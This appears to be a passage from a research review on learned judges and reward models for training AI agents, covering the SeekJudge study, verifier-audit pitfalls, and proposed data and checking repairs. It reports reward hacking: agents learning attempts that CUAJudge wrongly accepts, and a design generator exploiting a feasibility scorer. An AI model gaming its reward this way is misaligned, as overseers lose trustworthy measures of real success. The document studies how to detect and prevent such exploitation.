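*SeekJudge* reports the first direct comparison between training computer-use agents on a model's judgement and training them on the environment's programmed reward. Its judge is one 9-billion-parameter model used in four roles. Two roles write a text timeline of what the agent did and what changed on the screen. A third reads the timeline and asks questions about particular screenshots, and the fourth answers each question from a single image. The judge then scores the attempt on seven scales, such as progress and the strength of the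 evidence for success, and classifies every step. The reward combines a score for the whole attempt with the average score of its steps.

The study trained two agents with GRPO in three OSWorld domains: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system. Each domain had 12 to 24 training and test tasks. The programmed checkers measured success on the test tasks, whatever reward the agent had trained on. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are two other model-based judges. The figures are percentages averaged over the three domains.

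| Reward used in training | UI-TARS 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |

SeekJudge's average advantage over the programmed reward was 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15. Most of it came from UI-TARS. For Qwen3-VL, the gain of 1.5 points could easily be chance. The programmed reward did better on the training tasks (for Qwen3-VL, 56.2% against SeekJudge's 48.9%), so it may have led the agents to overfit to those few tasks.

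More detailed scores explain only part of the gain. On Impress, UI-TARS reached 30.4% with the programmed pass-or-fail reward and 35.9% with pass-or-fail verdicts from SeekJudge. A continuous score gave 33.6%, and adding the step scores gave 38.8%. A version that rewarded each step separately brought no consistent improvement.

SeekJudge uses labels, though it needs much less human labelling than a conventional reward model. A person scored about 20 attempts, which guided the wording of the prompts. Larger models then judged attempts at 10,905 tasks to produce the training data. Before reinforcement learning, a small statistical model learned to combine the judge's scores, using about 1,000 attempts labelled by OSWorld's checkers. On Impress, replacing this model with one that had seen no attempts from the training environments lowered success from 38.8% to 36.5%, still higher than with the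 programmed reward. But the replacement still needed labels, having been trained on three labelled benchmarks.

The study also ran the programmed checkers on the training attempts, which shows how far each judge's approval diverged from measured success. These are the changes in Qwen3-VL's pass rate over 75 training steps, in percentage points.

| Judge | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the checkers | Difference |
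|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

With CUAJudge, five sixths of the apparent improvement did not appear in the checkers' results. CUAJudge's pass rate began 7.4 points below the checkers' and ended 17.7 points above it. Some of the extra passes may be real successes, because OSWorld's checkers sometimes reject correct work. But the checkers stayed the same throughout training, so their mistakes can't easily explain so large a change. The agent had probably learned to produce attempts that CUAJudge wrongly accepted. The difference was even smaller for OS-Themis than for SeekJudge, but the agent trained with OS-Themis also improved less, so resistance to exploitation isn't enough to make a judge useful.

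### When a better agent makes a good scorer look bad

One response to exploitation is to keep testing the scorer on the agent's latest attempts and retrain it if its accuracy falls. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this can go wrong when a scorer checks only one of several conditions.

Suppose a speaker purchase must have the right wattage and the right price, and one scorer checks only the wattage. An auditor knows which purchases succeeded overall and calculates how often the scorer ranks a success above a failure. Let q be the share of failures that have the right wattage and fail only on price. The result is

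AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

where A_own is the AUC for successes against failures with the wrong wattage, and A_cross is the AUC for successes against failures with the right wattage.

An exact wattage scorer gives 1 to every purchase with the right wattage and 0 to every other purchase. It always ranks a success above a wrong-wattage failure, so A_own is 1. It gives a success and a wrong-price failure the same score, so A_cross is 0.5. The formula becomes

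AUC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

Early in training, the agent often gets the wattage wrong. If q is 0.2 at that stage, the exact scorer has an AUC of 0.9. Once the agent has learned to check the wattage, most of its remaining failures involve price. If q is then 0.9, the AUC falls to 0.55, barely better than guessing. The scorer is still exact, and the AUC falls only because the agent now fails in different ways.

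Cieślak and Łubiński found this pattern in a model that proposes engine designs, which had to be feasible and meet a mass requirement. Training raised the share of feasible designs from 26% to 87%, while the feasibility scorer's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.51. Yet in later tests the scorer still separated feasible from infeasible designs with an AUC of 0.94 or higher. An exact feasibility check showed a similar fall, from 0.833 to 0.515.

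The audit can even rank a worse scorer above a better one. In another version of the engine experiment, the learned scorer had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519, compared with 1 and 0.5 for the exact check. The learned scorer was slightly worse at its own task, but its scores contained a little information about mass. Its overall AUC is higher than the exact check's whenever q is above 0.64. At the measured q of 0.97, its AUC was 0.532, compared with 0.515 for the exact check.

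A low AUC can also indicate a real problem. In a separate test, an unrestricted design generator learned to exploit the feasibility scorer. Its designs had a predicted feasibility of 0.9999, but only 1.8% were feasible. The overall AUC doesn't show whether the agent is exploiting the scorer or the scorer is sound and the agent has mastered the condition it measures.

Retraining in response to a false alarm can damage the scorer. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with language models that design programs to analyse heart recordings on small devices. The scorer began with an AUC of 1.000 for checking whether a program was valid and fitted the device's time and memory limits. They then retrained it on recent designs labelled only by overall success. Its AUC for the same check fell to 0.88–0.91 with one type of scorer and 0.52–0.57 with the other. When they used the retrained scorers to choose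 among 16 designs, more of the chosen designs broke the limits.

Even with correct labels for the condition itself, the AUC fell to 0.765 in one of the four settings because the recent designs contained too few violations to learn from.

These experiments used small scorers and single outputs, not language models that judge an agent's trajectories. Cieślak and Łubiński also don't claim that any existing system retrains its scorers in exactly this way. The formula is exact, however, and applies to any scorer that checks one part of success. The damage from retraining could be much larger or smaller for a large reward model.

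### Better training examples

Chen and colleagues propose repairing ARMAP by training it on data with more complex and detailed conditions, and by using a general language model to adjust its scores, but they test neither repair. The first would directly address the fluoride mistake if each failed trajectory in the training data differed from its successful counterpart in only one condition.

Other work suggests that the choice of failures matters more than the number of examples. In one text-classification test, Cieślak and Łubiński kept only eight examples that violated the scorer's condition, and the scorer's AUC was 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised the AUC to 0.550, while adding 80 violations raised it to 0.606. They chose this test after seeing some of the data, so the result deserves less weight than one from a planned experiment. For large models, the best evidence for using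 harder failures is still Agrawal and colleagues' work on mathematics, which substantially reduced the acceptance of wrong steps.

The amount of training data also matters, particularly when a planner considers many attempts. Some of Shum and colleagues' reward models for coding that were trained on fewer than 5,000 examples made worse choices as the number of attempts grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved. ARMAP's training sets for WebShop and ScienceWorld each contain fewer than 5,000 pairs. The same threshold probably doesn't apply to ARMAP, because coding attempts are longer and more varied, but its data could easily be too small for a search over many attempts.

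Of these data repairs, keeping old failures in the training set has the strongest direct evidence. When Cieślak and Łubiński combined correctly labelled recent designs with an equal number from before the agent's training, the scorer's AUC for its condition stayed at 1.000 in all four settings. This takes little extra work, since developers already have the old attempts and their labels.

Choudhury's retraining on ALFWorld showed that fresh attempts are useful too. The scorer there predicted success on the whole task, so its labels could not become misleading in the same way when the agent mastered one condition. A mixture of old and new attempts is the sensible default, because the new ones expose the agent's latest exploits and the old ones keep the scorer trained on mistakes the agent no longer makes.

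### Better checks

Checking each condition separately, as Rosset and colleagues' judge does, would also help with the fluoride mistake, because a good price could no longer hide a missing ingredient. In a related result from *SeekJudge*, letting the judge ask questions about single screenshots raised its F1 score from 72.6 to 74.9 on whole attempts and from 38.7 to 45.7 on wrong steps. In another of the study's tests, a different judge read all its screenshots together, and its F1 score fell from 68 to 61 as their number grew, even though the decisive screenshot was always included.

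Separate checks still depend on what the agent opened, unless the judge can look further. The audit problem also applies to each check, so developers have to test each one on cases that violate its condition.

A general model would probably help with the animal lifespans, since even small current models correctly answer that chipmunks outlive dragonflies. But the evidence doesn't support simply replacing a trained scorer with a larger general model. The untrained 72-billion-parameter judge was useless for training SEAgent, and a prompted Llama 70B chose worse attempts than ARMAP's small reward model. Training a small judge on larger models' verdicts has worked better. With the *SeekJudge* framework, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model had a precision of 46.3% on AgentRewardBench, while the trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 74.2%. The two models have different bases, so training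 may not account for the whole difference.

The SWE-RM design is a good way to use a programmed check where one exists. The check determines which attempts rank higher, and the learned score adds detail. The same idea works for part of a task. A program can compare a product's price with the limit in the instruction, so the reward model needn't learn arithmetic and the agent can't exploit the model's mistakes about price. But tests can be wrong or incomplete, and giving them priority preserves their errors.

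### A small sample of human verdicts

For tasks with no checker, people can judge a random sample of the attempts the scorer accepts at regular intervals during training. Suppose 80% of accepted attempts are real successes at first and 55% are later. With 100 verdicts each time, the 25-point drop would be about four times its standard error, so the auditor would almost certainly notice it. Detecting a fall from 80% to 76% at two standard errors would take nearly 900 verdicts each time. A small sample can therefore catch exploitation on the scale seen with CUAJudge, but it could easily miss a gradual decline.

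Testing a scorer for one condition takes more planning. To find 50 purchases with the wrong wattage, an auditor would need to label about 63 failures when q is 0.2, but about 500 when q is 0.9. If the agent has stopped making the mistake, the auditor has to use old failures or create new ones on purpose.
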